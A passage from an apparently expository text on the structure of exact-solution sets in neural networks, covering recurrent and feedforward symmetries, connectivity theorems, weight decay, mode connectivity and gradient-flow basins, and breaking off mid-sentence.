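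In larger networks the families can be large. For a nonsingular diagonalisable A of any size, Dolcetti and Pertici prove that the real square roots form a finite collection of closed smooth surfaces, some of which may be single points. Each surface corresponds to one way of dividing the copies of every eigenvalue between its possible roots. For example, if N neurons must return every state unchanged after two steps, W can have any number u of eigenvalues equal to 1, and the rest must equal −1. Their description implies that the roots with a given u form one connected surface of dimension 2u(N − u). With ten neurons there are eleven such surfaces. Two are the points I and −I, and the largest has dimension 50 in a space of 100 weights.

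These families can also disappear when the target changes slightly. Changing the identity to diag(1, 1.01) leaves four isolated roots, and changing −I to diag(−1, −1.01) leaves none. Cooper's theorem makes this unsurprising, because it gives the expected dimension of the solution set after a small change in the data. If the data completely determine a nonsingular A, a linear recurrent network without input or output weights has isolated solutions or none, except for special targets. The corresponding feedforward network always has a family of solutions, because W₁ can be any invertible matrix, with W₂ = AW₁⁻¹.

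### Input and output weights

Most recurrent networks receive input through one set of weights and produce output through another. In a linear network with state h, input weight vector b and output weight vector c, each new state is Wh plus b times the input, and the output is cᵀh. A single input of 1 then produces the output cᵀWⁿb after n further steps.

Now take any invertible P and make three replacements:

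- W becomes PWP⁻¹.
- b becomes Pb.
- cᵀ becomes cᵀP⁻¹.

The state becomes Ph, and the factors of P cancel in cᵀWⁿb for every n, so the output is unchanged for any input sequence. P no longer has to commute with anything. With N neurons, P has N² adjustable entries, so a task can have an N²-dimensional family of solutions even if it specifies the output for every possible input.

This family can have two parts, because a matrix cannot change continuously from a positive to a negative determinant while staying invertible. A reflection P may therefore take a solution from one part to the other. A spare neuron with no connections to the rest joins the two parts. Reversing its sign changes none of the weights, so combining this reversal with the reflection gives a P with positive determinant that leads to the same solution.

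The earlier two-neuron task allowed no such changes. Its starting state and target were the values of particular neurons, and only the identity matrix leaves both (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged.

### One equation for a whole network

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, study a memory task for which a linear network has an especially large solution set. The network runs in continuous time and has N neurons. At time 0 it receives a brief pulse of size z, and at time τ its output must equal z. The loss ignores the output at all other times. Without recurrent weights, each neuron's activity would decay as e⁻ᵗ, so the state changes at the rate (W − I)x, where x is the state. Because the network is linear, it succeeds for every z if

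cᵀe^((W−I)τ)b = 1.

The left side is the gain, the output at time τ for a pulse of size 1. The matrix exponential e^((W−I)τ) maps the initial state to the state at time τ, as Wⁿ does for n steps. There is one equation for N² + 2N weights, and at every solution a small change in b can change the gain, so the solution set has dimension N² + 2N − 1 everywhere.

Any W can be part of a solution. A matrix exponential is always invertible, so some pulse direction produces a nonzero output at time τ, and scaling b makes the gain 1. Qian and Pehlevan construct such solutions with random recurrent weights. When those weights are weak, most of the signal decays during the delay, so the input weights must grow exponentially with τ to compensate.

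With two or more neurons, the solution set is connected. On a path from one solution to another, the recurrent weights first shrink gradually to zero while b changes to keep the state at time τ the same. Next, that state and the output weights c change to those of the second solution, keeping the output at 1 and going around the origin where necessary. The recurrent weights then grow to those of the second solution, with b again adjusted. Every network on this path is exact. If both endpoints are stable, meaning that their activity eventually dies away, every network between them is stable too. In the middle of the path, where there is no recurrence, activity decays by a factor of about 148 for τ = 5, and larger input or output weights make up for this.

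The solutions form a continuous family because the input weights b and output weights c can compensate for any change in W, even though the network reuses W at every moment and the task specifies no intermediate state. Making b and c trainable also joins the two pieces of the solution set for the network that had to return −x, because the weights between the neurons can pass through zero if c can supply the minus sign.

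Within this piece, Qian and Pehlevan describe two very different ways of remembering the stimulus. They hold the length of c at 1 and compare solutions by the size of their weights and by their total activity. When the delay is at least 1, the stable solutions with the smallest weights approach W = ccᵀ, a rank-one matrix. Input, memory and output all use the direction c, and activity along it barely decays. The network holds z in this persistent mode throughout the delay, so its output is near z at other times as well. Training from small weights also leads towards this kind of solution.

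A long feedforward chain is much better for keeping activity low. Each neuron amplifies the pulse and passes it to the next, and the last one drives the output. Every neuron decays at the rate N/τ, so the pulse reaches the output at about the right time and then dies away. Total activity, measured as the squared length of the state added up over time, is about πτ/N for a pulse of size 1. A longer chain can therefore make activity arbitrarily small, but this requires large weights. No network of N neurons can get below τ/N. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised both activity and weights, the optimal networks they found numerically resembled chains with some feedback, and the rank of W grew as the penalty on weights fell.

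A change of hidden coordinates cannot turn the persistent mode into the chain, because it preserves the eigenvalues of W and the output at all times, and the two networks differ in both. The path between them exists because the output is specified at only one time. A coordinate change can, however, turn a chain with weak links and a strong input into one with strong links and a weak input. These two chains give the same output at all times, but the second has less activity in its early neurons.

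Lower activity makes the output more sensitive to noise. For a pulse of size 1, let the vector q(t) measure how much a small disturbance to each neuron at time t would change the output at time τ. The dot product of q(t) and the state x(t) equals the gain, so in every exact solution it is 1 throughout the delay. If x(t) is small, q(t) must therefore be large. Qian and Pehlevan conclude that total activity times total sensitivity, both measured in the same way, is at least τ². Exact solutions can thus differ greatly in how much a disturbance changes their output.

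### What tanh neurons change

In a discrete-time tanh network, the new state is tanh(Wh + b·u), where u is the input and tanh acts on each neuron separately. The same change of coordinates leaves the output alone only if P·tanh(z) = tanh(Pz) for every vector z. Suppose only entry j of z is nonzero, with the value s. For each row i of P this requires

Pᵢⱼ·tanh(s) = tanh(Pᵢⱼ·s).

As s grows, the left side approaches Pᵢⱼ and the right side approaches 1, −1 or 0, so every entry of P is one of these three values. A row can't contain two nonzero entries, because for large inputs of suitable signs the left side would approach 2, but tanh never exceeds 1. P can therefore only renumber neurons and flip their signs, which gives 2ᴺ·N! possible changes, or 8 for two neurons and more than 3.7 billion for ten.

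This calculation doesn't rule out two tanh networks computing the same function without being related by a change of coordinates. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, ruled this out for continuous-time networks under mild conditions on the weights. They proved that two such networks with the same outputs for all inputs have the same number of neurons, and the same weights up to renumbering and sign flips. The tanh networks with a given input–output behaviour are therefore isolated points, rather than the N²-dimensional family found in the linear case.

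A finite training set doesn't determine a recurrent network's behaviour on every input sequence. A recurrent network of ten tanh neurons with one input and one output has 120 weights, not counting biases. If exact solutions exist for training data with 30 target numbers, Cooper's count (weights minus target numbers) gives families of dimension 90.

The tanh network of Turner and colleagues has four weights and two target numbers, so we would expect its solutions to form two-dimensional families. In a sample of 10,000 training runs, a flat plane through three chosen solutions accounted for 94 percent of the variance among all the solutions found. This is consistent with two-dimensional families, but the plane can't show how a curved surface of solutions continues outside it, or whether two regions meet there.

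Qian and Pehlevan found that tanh networks can also solve a memory task in different ways. They trained networks to remember a value of 1 or −1 through a delay, then hold their output near that value for a short period. Networks trained with a strong penalty on weights stored the two values in two stable fixed points. When the penalty was weak enough, the fixed points disappeared and the networks used carefully timed transient activity instead. The networks were trained with competing penalties, so they are only approximate solutions, and the experiment does not test whether a path of exact solutions connects the two mechanisms.

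### When every neuron's response is known

Recurrence creates no branches if the data specify every neuron's activity. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (Biswas and Fitzgerald, 2020) studies networks of threshold-linear (ReLU) neurons. The data give every neuron's steady response to each input pattern, and the task is to find weights that make these responses fixed points.

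At a fixed point, each neuron's activity equals the ReLU of its weighted inputs. Some of these inputs come from other recurrent neurons, but the data specify those neurons' activities, so the only unknowns in a neuron's equations are its own incoming weights. These weights appear in no other neuron's equations, so the recurrent problem splits into one feedforward problem per neuron.

Suppose a ReLU neuron with two inputs and weights w₁ and w₂ should respond with 1 when both inputs are 1, and with 0 when the inputs are 1 and −1. The first response requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The second requires only w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative sum. A linear neuron would have the single solution w₁ = w₂ = ½, but the ReLU neuron has a half-line of solutions starting at that point. Along it, w₁ can be positive, zero or negative, but w₂ is always at least ½. An infinite family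 of solutions can therefore still determine the sign of a connection, which Biswas and Fitzgerald want to predict for biological circuits.

In general, each pattern to which a neuron responds gives one linear equation for its incoming weights, and each pattern to which it stays silent gives one linear inequality. Biswas and Fitzgerald assume that there are no more patterns than incoming weights, and that the patterns of activity reaching each neuron are linearly independent. Under these assumptions, exact solutions always exist. Because the constraints are linear, the solutions form a convex set, which means that every point on the straight line between two solutions is also a solution. The solution set of the whole recurrent network is therefore a single connected piece.

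In a numerical test, Biswas and Fitzgerald used a network of four recurrent neurons and seven input neurons. The neuron they examined had ten incoming weights and was active in three of eight patterns, so its solutions form a seven-dimensional family. They used gradient descent to find about 4,500 networks that approximately produced the required responses, and these networks spread out in the direction that the inequalities leave open, as expected from the geometry.

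The convexity argument does not account for stability, and a network may not settle at the right fixed point if that point is unstable. Requiring stability removes some of the solutions, and the remaining set may no longer be convex. Biswas and Fitzgerald also leave open what happens when some neurons are unobserved.

In the two-neuron task, the separate branches arise because the loss leaves the intermediate states free, so the tied weights enter the equations as powers of W instead of linearly. The stimulus-recall task also has tied weights and unspecified intermediate states, but its solutions form one connected piece, so this combination makes branches possible but does not guarantee them.

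### Answers on the right side of a threshold

Most targets so far have been exact numbers, but many tasks require only a decision, such as whether the next digit is 0 or 1, and any output on the correct side of a threshold counts as correct. If the loss is the number of wrong decisions, an exact solution has to satisfy inequalities instead of equations. If a network gets every example in a finite training set right with some margin, it will still get them all right after any small enough change to its weights. The solution set therefore contains an open region with as many dimensions as there are weights.

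This argument fails when inputs can be arbitrarily long, because small errors could accumulate until one answer is wrong. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) proves that open regions of solutions still exist for a tanh network that adds binary numbers of any length. At each step, the network receives one digit of each number, starting with the rightmost, and outputs one digit of the sum. It must remember whether to carry a 1 to the next position.

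A version with three tanh neurons is the easiest to follow. Let S be the sum of the two incoming digits, so S is 0, 1 or 2. The first neuron, h₁, stores the carry, with a value near −1 for no carry and near 1 for a carry. The new values are

- h₁ = tanh(4S + 2h₁ − 4.5)
- h₂ = tanh(4S + 2h₁ − 1)
- h₃ = tanh(4S + 2h₁ − 8)

where h₁ on the right is the old value. Let T be S plus the old carry. Then h₁ becomes positive if T is at least 2, h₂ if T is at least 1, and h₃ if T is 3. The network outputs the digit 1 if −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is positive, which happens when T is 1 or 3.

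A recurrent network with two neurons can add binary numbers. Anselmi trained one on all 256 additions of numbers with up to four binary digits, then rounded its weights by hand. In the rounded network, the next state depends on the old one only through Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂. A Z between −0.058 and 0.015 means no carry, and a Z between 0.21 and 0.283 means a carry. The output digit is 1 if Y = 4h₁ + h₂ + 1 is positive. For each old carry and digit sum, Anselmi calculated the range of the new Z and a bound on Y.

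| Old carry | S | New Z | New carry | Y | Output digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.0115 to 0.0061 | 0 | at most −0.3814 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.0487 to −0.0380 | 0 | at least 0.0687 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2150 to 0.2760 | 1 | at most −0.4659 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0510 to −0.0351 | 0 | at least 0.1137 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2262 to 0.2766 | 1 | at most −0.4701 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2164 to 0.2443 | 1 | at least 0.0468 | 1 |

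Each row gives the correct digit and the correct new carry. The new Z lies strictly inside one of the two intervals, so the same calculation applies at every later step. The network therefore adds numbers of any length without error. Each condition holds with a margin, so it still holds after small changes to any of the 16 weights and biases. This gives a 16-dimensional open region of exact solutions. Anselmi makes the same argument for the three-neuron network.

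Some solutions have no such margin. In another three-neuron network that Anselmi constructs, the carry neuron follows h₁ = tanh(2S + h₁ − 2). While S is 1, this reduces to h₁ = tanh(h₁), so in exact arithmetic the stored value shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, and the carry is never lost. Making the bias slightly more negative would eventually push a positive value below zero and lose the carry. The solution is therefore exact for inputs of any length, but some networks arbitrarily close to it fail on a long enough input.

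Whether a region of weights is exact also depends on the loss. The common cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Anselmi trained with a loss that is zero when the network gives the correct digit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. The rounded two-neuron network gives some correct digits a probability only slightly above one half, so it is not an exact solution under this loss. It is exact only if the loss is the number of wrong digits.

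Anselmi uses the open regions to explain why training can find an exact adder with weights of limited precision. Because the regions are open, the weights need not hit a single point, but a region may still be very small, and the proof gives no estimate of its size. The proof also does not show how many separate regions there are. Swapping the two neurons and flipping their signs turns one region into eight copies, and paths of exact adders may or may not connect them.

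## Are the exact solutions of a feedforward network always connected?

The exact solutions of a feedforward network are not always connected. The solution set w₁·w₂ = 1 of the two-weight feedforward network is a hyperbola with two separate arms, and that of the small feedforward XOR network has eight separate pieces. The untied version of the two-neuron task has a connected solution set, partly because its single training input leaves half of the end-to-end matrix unconstrained. With more data, a feedforward solution set can also split into separate pieces, depending largely on how many spare neurons the network has.

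### Determinant signs in deep linear networks

The exact solutions of a linear network with l square layers form 2ˡ⁻¹ separate pieces if the data determine the whole end-to-end matrix, as in the earlier count for layers of two neurons. To prove this, Zhao and colleagues take l layers of h neurons and h training examples, and assume that the square matrices of inputs X and targets Y are invertible. An exact solution satisfies Wₗ…W₂W₁X = Y, so every layer must be invertible because Y is.

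Their proof matches the solution set with a simpler space. The first l − 1 layers can be any invertible matrices. The last layer then has exactly one possible value,

Wₗ = YX⁻¹(Wₗ₋₁…W₁)⁻¹,

which varies continuously with the others. The solution set is therefore a copy of the space of l − 1 independent invertible matrices. Invertible matrices of any size form two pieces, one with positive and one with negative determinants, so the solution set has 2ˡ⁻¹ pieces, one for each pattern of signs. Three layers give four pieces, whether each layer has one neuron or a thousand.

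If h is at least two, these pieces are copies of one another. Swapping two neurons in the first hidden layer swaps two rows of W₁ and two columns of W₂, which reverses the sign of both determinants. To bring one solution into the same piece as another, we can go through the hidden layers in order, swapping two neurons in a layer whenever the determinant of its incoming weight matrix has the wrong sign. The last determinant then has the right sign because the data fix the product of all the determinants. The solution set still has 2ˡ⁻¹ pieces, but once the neurons of one solution have been reordered this way, a path of exact solutions connects it to the other.

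A skip connection carries a signal around one or more layers and adds it to their output. Zhao and colleagues study three layers with one weight each and a skip around the first two. If the input 1 has the target 1, the condition for an exact solution is

w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1.

Without the skip, the condition is w₃w₂w₁ = 1, so no weight can be zero, and the solutions form four separate pieces, one for each combination of signs of w₁ and w₂. With the skip, w₁ can be zero because the input still reaches the third layer. In the proof, the solutions with w₁ ≠ 0 form four pieces, and those with w₁ = 0 form a line on which w₃ = 1 and w₂ is arbitrary. This line joins two of the four pieces, leaving three. Solving for w₃ also gives three pieces, because each point of the (w₁, w₂) plane off the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1 determines one solution, and the hyperbola divides the plane into three regions, one between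 its branches and one beyond each branch.

The sign argument applies only to square matrices. If a linear network has h inputs, h outputs and a single hidden layer of h + 1 neurons, W₁ has more rows than columns and therefore no determinant. The full-rank matrices of this shape form a single piece, and the W₂ that give an exact solution with a given W₁ form a flat space, so the solution set is connected. With h = 1, this is the feedforward network that returned −x. The general theorem of Trager and colleagues covers the case where the end-to-end matrix has the highest rank the narrowest layer allows. The number of pieces then doubles for each hidden layer exactly as wide as that rank, and wider hidden layers don't change it.

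### One spare neuron per layer

Spare neurons also connect exact solutions in many nonlinear networks. Şimşek and colleagues start with a minimal network, which has no surplus neurons. Its exact solutions are isolated points that differ only in how the hidden neurons are numbered. If every hidden layer gains one neuron, all of these solutions become part of a single connected set of exact solutions.

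Suppose the minimal network has one hidden neuron and outputs 3·σ(2x), where σ is the activation. A network with two hidden neurons can produce the same output if the second has an outgoing weight of 0, and the second neuron's incoming weight then has no effect. The two neurons can swap roles in three steps.

| | Into neuron 1 | Out of neuron 1 | Into neuron 2 | Out of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
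| Start | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After step 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In step 1, neuron 2 has no effect on the output, so its incoming weight can change from 5 to 2. The two neurons then respond identically, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Step 2 gradually shifts the outgoing weight of 3 from neuron 1 to neuron 2, keeping the sum constant. Neuron 1 now has no effect, and step 3 changes its incoming weight to 5. The network computes 3·σ(2x) throughout and ends as the original network with its two neurons renumbered.

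Each step runs along a straight line of exact solutions, so the expanded set consists of three lines. For a minimal network of two neurons, with incoming weight vectors u and v, expanded to three neurons, Şimşek and colleagues count 12 flat subspaces. In six of them, one neuron has u, one has v and the third has an outgoing weight of zero, and the neurons can be in any of 3! = 6 orders. In the other six, two neurons share one of the vectors and the third has the other, which allows three orders when u is repeated and three when v is. Each subspace meets two of the other kind, so the twelve form a ring. The subspaces with the neurons ordered u, v and v, u, and the zero-weight neuron third, are on opposite sides of the ring.

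Expanding three neurons to four gives 60 subspaces. These are again all connected, because any renumbering of the neurons is a series of swaps and each swap can use the spare neuron. In a deeper network, the counts for each layer multiply, so two hidden layers that each grow from two neurons to three give 12 × 12 = 144 subspaces.

This argument connects the copies of one minimal solution, but a finite training set may have other kinds of exact solutions. Şimşek and colleagues rule these out only when the data cover the whole input space and the activation meets a technical condition that the ordinary sigmoid fails. In their test with an activation that meets the condition, all 50 networks of width 10 learned the function of a network of width 4 to a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the four original neurons or part of a group whose outgoing weights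 cancelled.

Their analysis leaves out ReLU networks, which also have the rescaling symmetry. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, describe every exact solution for one ReLU case. The targets come from a network with M hidden neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The inputs cover a sphere, and all outgoing weights stay at 1. In an exact solution of a wider network, each neuron's incoming weight vector is either zero or points in the same direction as one of the M originals, and the lengths of the vectors that share a direction add up to 1. If the wider network has at least 2M − 1 neurons, a path of at most four straight segments of exact solutions joins any two solutions. In much wider networks, two segments are usually enough. For M = 4 and 100 neurons, their bound gives a probability of about 99 percent that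 two segments can join two randomly picked solutions.

### More neurons than training examples

The neurons discussed so far were redundant on every input, but a neuron can also be redundant on the training data alone. With N training examples, a neuron's responses form a list of N numbers. Among N + 1 such lists, at least one is a linear combination of the others. We can therefore gradually shift that neuron's outgoing weights onto the other neurons without changing any training output. Once its outgoing weights reach zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output.

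Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, uses this to prove a general theorem. For any level of the loss, the weight settings at or below that level form a connected set. If exact solutions exist, they are the settings at or below level zero, so they are connected as well. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The first hidden layer has at least N + 1 neurons.
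- The widths of the later layers decrease towards the output.
- The activation is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor, meets this condition, but plain ReLU doesn't.

To join two exact solutions, Nguyen first changes each one, at constant loss, until the responses of its first hidden layer have rank N. Nguyen then uses the free neuron to replace the first-layer neurons of one solution with those of the other, one at a time. Once the first layers match, a straight line between the two sets of outgoing weights completes the path in a network with one hidden layer, because the loss is convex in those weights. For deeper networks, the last step uses a theorem from Nguyen's earlier *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), which had required a first layer of 2N neurons.

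With one hidden neuron fewer than Nguyen's theorem assumes, the set of exact solutions can be disconnected. An example is a network with two hidden neurons and two training examples, whose targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let H be the 2×2 matrix of the neurons' responses, with a row for each example, and V the matrix of outgoing weights. An exact solution satisfies HV = I, so H must be invertible. Swapping the neurons swaps the columns of H and reverses the sign of its determinant. Any continuous path from a solution to the same solution with its neurons swapped must therefore pass through det H = 0, where no V can fit the targets. With three hidden neurons, Nguyen's theorem applies and the solution set is connected.

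The general form of this counterexample needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, because the targets of that many examples must be linearly independent. It therefore doesn't show whether the exact solutions are connected at width N in a network with a single output.

### A disconnected dataset for every width

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* that no fixed width guarantees a connected solution set for every dataset, although Nguyen's theorem may suggest otherwise. For every number h, they construct a dataset that two hidden neurons can fit, but on which the exact solutions of a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden neurons are disconnected.

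The first group of examples has the target 1 and all the others have the target 0. In one exact solution, one neuron responds to example i of the first group with the value i, another responds with i − 1, and the output is the difference. The remaining neurons do nothing. In another, each of the h neurons responds with 1 to every h-th example of the group, and the output is the sum of the responses.

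The outgoing weights are all positive in the h-neuron solution, and one of them is negative in the two-neuron solution. On any path from the first to the second, some outgoing weight must reach zero before any becomes negative. At that point at most h − 1 neurons contribute, all with positive weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that such a network can't fit the data. With only positive weights, no neuron can cancel another's unwanted response, so the examples with target 0 restrict how each neuron can respond. At least one neuron would have to cover two of the h shares, and with these inputs it would respond more strongly to some examples than to others, although they all have the same target.

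The construction is consistent with Nguyen's theorem, under which a network of the kind Nguyen describes has a connected solution set once it is wider than the number of training examples. The construction uses more than three times as many training examples as hidden neurons, and at a fixed width, a larger dataset can disconnect the solutions. Nguyen's theorem as stated also doesn't cover plain ReLU. The example is consistent with the result about one spare neuron too, because the h-neuron solution agrees with the two-neuron solution on the training data but not on all inputs, so it is not an expanded copy of it.

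Kuditipudi and colleagues also give a condition for a path to exist. They call a solution dropout-stable if removing half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescaling the rest leaves the loss almost unchanged. If the loss stays at exactly zero after this removal for each of two solutions, a path of exact solutions joins them. With one hidden layer, the path first moves the outgoing weights in a straight line to those of the halved network. The loss is zero at both ends of this line and convex along it, so it stays at zero. The unused neurons then change to match those of the second solution, and the outgoing weights shift to that half. The h-neuron solution fails the condition because removing any neuron leaves its share of the examples with an output of 0.

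### A staircase of widths under weight decay

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The best settings then minimise the sum of loss and penalty, and their loss is usually above zero, so they are not exact solutions. But their geometry shows what happens at widths between that of the narrowest possible network and the number of training examples.

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. They prove that all the best networks give the same outputs on the training data, and that each neuron's incoming weights point in one of a finite list of directions. A best network can then be described by how much of each direction it uses. If the number of neurons were unlimited, the possible amounts would form a convex polytope,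 which is connected. A network with m neurons can represent only the points that use at most m directions, and these may be disconnected.

Two critical widths describe how the pieces merge. The smaller, m\*, is the number of neurons in the smallest best network. The larger, M\*, is the most neurons a best network can have while the neurons' responses to the training data remain linearly independent. For n training examples, the stages are:

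| Width m | Set of best networks |
|---|---|
| m = m\* | finitely many isolated points |
| m\* + 1 or more | contains at least one continuous family |
| m = M\* | disconnected, with at least one isolated point |
| M\* + 1 or more | no isolated points, and paths join all renumberings of a solution |
| the smaller of m\* + M\* and n + 1, or more | one connected piece |

Their toy example has two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. Each neuron has a bias, and the penalty is β/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with β = 0.1. Two networks fit the points equally well with the same penalty. One uses a single neuron's bias to produce a constant, and the other uses two neurons that each respond to one point and output zero at the other. In both cases, the optimal output at the training points is 0.95, slightly below the target because of the penalty. At x = 0, the constant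 network still outputs 0.95, while the two-neuron network outputs 0.475.

With one neuron, the constant solution is the only optimal network. With two neurons, its neuron can be split into two constant neurons in any proportion, which gives a continuous arc. The two-neuron fit and the copy with its neurons swapped are isolated points, so the set has three pieces. With three neurons, the network can combine both ways of fitting the points and move gradually from one to the other, so the set is connected. The predicted width for a single piece is also 3, since m\* = 1, M\* = 2 and n = 2.

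*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, July 2026) fully describes the sets of exact solutions for networks with one input and no biases. Such a ReLU network can only produce one slope for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. To return |x|, for example, it needs one neuron with a positive incoming weight for the positive inputs and another with a negative incoming weight for the negative inputs, so a single neuron isn't enough. With two neurons, either can handle the positive inputs, so the solution set has two separate pieces, and within each piece each neuron's weights can be rescaled. With three or more neurons, the solution set is connected.

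Weight decay leaves this connectivity almost unchanged but greatly reduces the dimension of the solution set. For a wide network with m neurons, the dimension falls from 2m − 2 to m − 2, because the penalty forces each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to have the same absolute value. These one-input networks don't have the intermediate stage of the staircase, where isolated points exist alongside continuous families.

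Eshima and Yamada also consider networks of width m in which the output is divided by mᵃ and the penalty coefficient is m⁻ᵟ. If δ is smaller than a, the penalty shrinks more slowly than the output as the width grows, and the only optimum in a sufficiently wide network has all weights equal to zero. This holds for any number of inputs. In their experiments, the weights collapsed to zero in this case with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with AdamW, a common optimiser.

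### Paths of nearly constant loss

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues looked for connecting paths in practical networks. According to *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), they trained networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from different random starting weights, and found curves between the trained networks along which the loss hardly changed. This is now called mode connectivity. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports an algorithm that finds such paths reliably, and hypothesizes that all networks trained by stochastic gradient descent lie in one connected region of low loss.

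These experiments connect trained networks with low loss, not exact solutions, and the loss along the connecting paths is only nearly constant. The set of low-loss networks can have a different number of connected pieces from the set of exact solutions. For example, the solutions of w₁·w₂ = 0.01 form two separate curves, but a path through the origin joins them, and its loss never exceeds 0.0001. In a numerical search, the two curves would probably appear connected.

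The paths are usually not straight. Kuditipudi and colleagues connected two CIFAR-10 image classifiers by a path of several segments along which the loss stayed fairly low. On the straight line between the same two networks, the loss rose as high as 2.34 and the accuracy fell as low as 10 percent, which is no better than guessing among the ten classes.

Two solutions can be in the same connected piece even if the loss is high on the straight line between them. On the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1, the points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are on the same arm. Halfway between them, both weights are 5.05, the output is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that for networks with a rescaling symmetry in the last two layers, the loss on the straight line between two exact solutions in the same piece can be arbitrarily large.

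### Spare neurons in a recurrent network

None of these theorems covers recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at each time step. Kuditipudi and colleagues extend theirs to convolutional networks, but those share weights only within a layer.

The steps with a spare neuron also work in recurrent networks if all neurons start in the same state and the output is a weighted sum of their activities. A neuron with no outgoing weights to the other neurons or to the output can have any incoming weights. If its incoming weights match those of another neuron, the two neurons have the same activity at every step, and the outgoing weights can be shifted gradually from one to the other. One spare neuron is therefore enough to connect all renumberings of a recurrent solution.

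With more spare neurons, even solutions that work differently can be connected. Suppose two exact solutions each leave at least half of the neurons unused. After renumbering, the active neurons of the second solution fit into the unused half of the first without affecting its output. The output weights can then change in a straight line from the first solution's values to the second's. Along this line, the network's output is a weighted average of the two solutions' outputs, so it always equals the target.

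If a recurrent network is wide enough, half of its neurons can always become unused. With N training sequences of T steps, each neuron's activity consists of NT numbers, so at most NT neurons can have linearly independent activities. The outgoing weights of the other neurons can be shifted onto these without changing any neuron's activity on the training sequences. The exact solutions of a recurrent network with at least 2NT neurons are therefore connected.

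For ten sequences of 100 steps, this means 2,000 neurons, which is sufficient, though far fewer may be enough. The two-neuron task doesn't meet the conditions, because its neurons start in different states and it has no output weights to move.

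## Which exact solution does gradient descent reach from a random start?

When a network has a continuous family of exact solutions, possibly in several separate pieces, the solution that training reaches depends on the starting weights. The basin of a solution or piece is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. For the smallest networks, we can find the basins exactly by following gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

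### Two weights and one equation

Take the two linear neurons in a row, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², and write e = 1 − w₁w₂ for the error. Under gradient flow,

dw₁/dt = 2e·w₂ and dw₂/dt = 2e·w₁.

The squares w₁² and w₂² then both change at the rate 4e·w₁w₂, so their difference C = w₁² − w₂² is a conserved quantity, meaning a function of the weights that keeps its starting value throughout training. Adding the two equations shows that the sum w₁ + w₂ changes at the rate 2e·(w₁ + w₂), so it never changes sign.

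These two facts determine where training ends. Both weights are positive on one arm of the solution hyperbola and negative on the other, so the sign of the sum selects the arm. The curve of constant C crosses that arm at exactly one point, where

w₁² = (C + √(C² + 4))/2.

The start (2, −0.5) has C = 3.75 and a positive sum, so training ends at (2, 0.5). First w₁ falls to about 1.94 while w₂ rises to zero, and then both rise.

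The basins of the two arms are the half-planes on either side of the line w₁ + w₂ = 0. A start on the line flows to the origin, where the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero, but a random start lands on the line with probability zero. If the starting distribution is symmetric about zero, half of the runs end on each arm.

The larger the starting weights, the more the runs on one arm can differ. If both weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, |C| is at most 0.01 and each weight ends within 0.3 percent of 1 or −1, so the runs reach almost the same solution apart from the sign. If they start between −3 and 3, |w₁| can end anywhere from about 0.33 to 3.02.

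Real training uses finite steps, which conserve C only approximately. With step size η, each step multiplies C by 1 − 4η²e². From the start (2, −0.5) with η = 0.01, the first step reduces C by 0.16 percent. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, can change C much more. When the slopes are steady, it moves all weights at roughly the same speed. If the speeds were exactly equal, training from (2, 0) would end at about (2.41, 0.41), whereas gradient flow ends at (2.06, 0.49).

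### One weight used two or three times

If the two weights are tied, the loss is (w² − 1)² and dw/dt = 4w(1 − w²). Any positive start leads to w = 1, and any negative start leads to w = −1.

With three steps, the only exact solution is w = 1, and

dw/dt = 6w²(1 − w³).

The right side is never negative for w below 1, so a negative weight moves up towards zero. The factor w² slows it so much near zero that it never gets there. After a long time t, the weight is about −1/(6t) and the loss is still about 1. Every negative start fails this way, and half of the runs start negative if the starting distribution is symmetric. The same happens for any odd number of steps of three or more.

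The untied network with three weights does not have this problem. Its flow conserves the differences between the squares w₁², w₂² and w₃². If the weights start with different absolute values, at most one can be zero at a time, but the flow can only stall where at least two are zero. Almost every start therefore leads to an exact solution. From (−0.6, −0.5, −0.4), the third weight passes through zero and training ends near (−1.05, −1.00, 0.95). The tied network starting at −0.5 can't do this because all copies of its weight have the same sign.

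### Conserved quantities in larger linear networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, write out the gradient flow for a linear network with one hidden layer. Let uᵢ be the weights into hidden neuron i and vᵢ the weights out of it. Then

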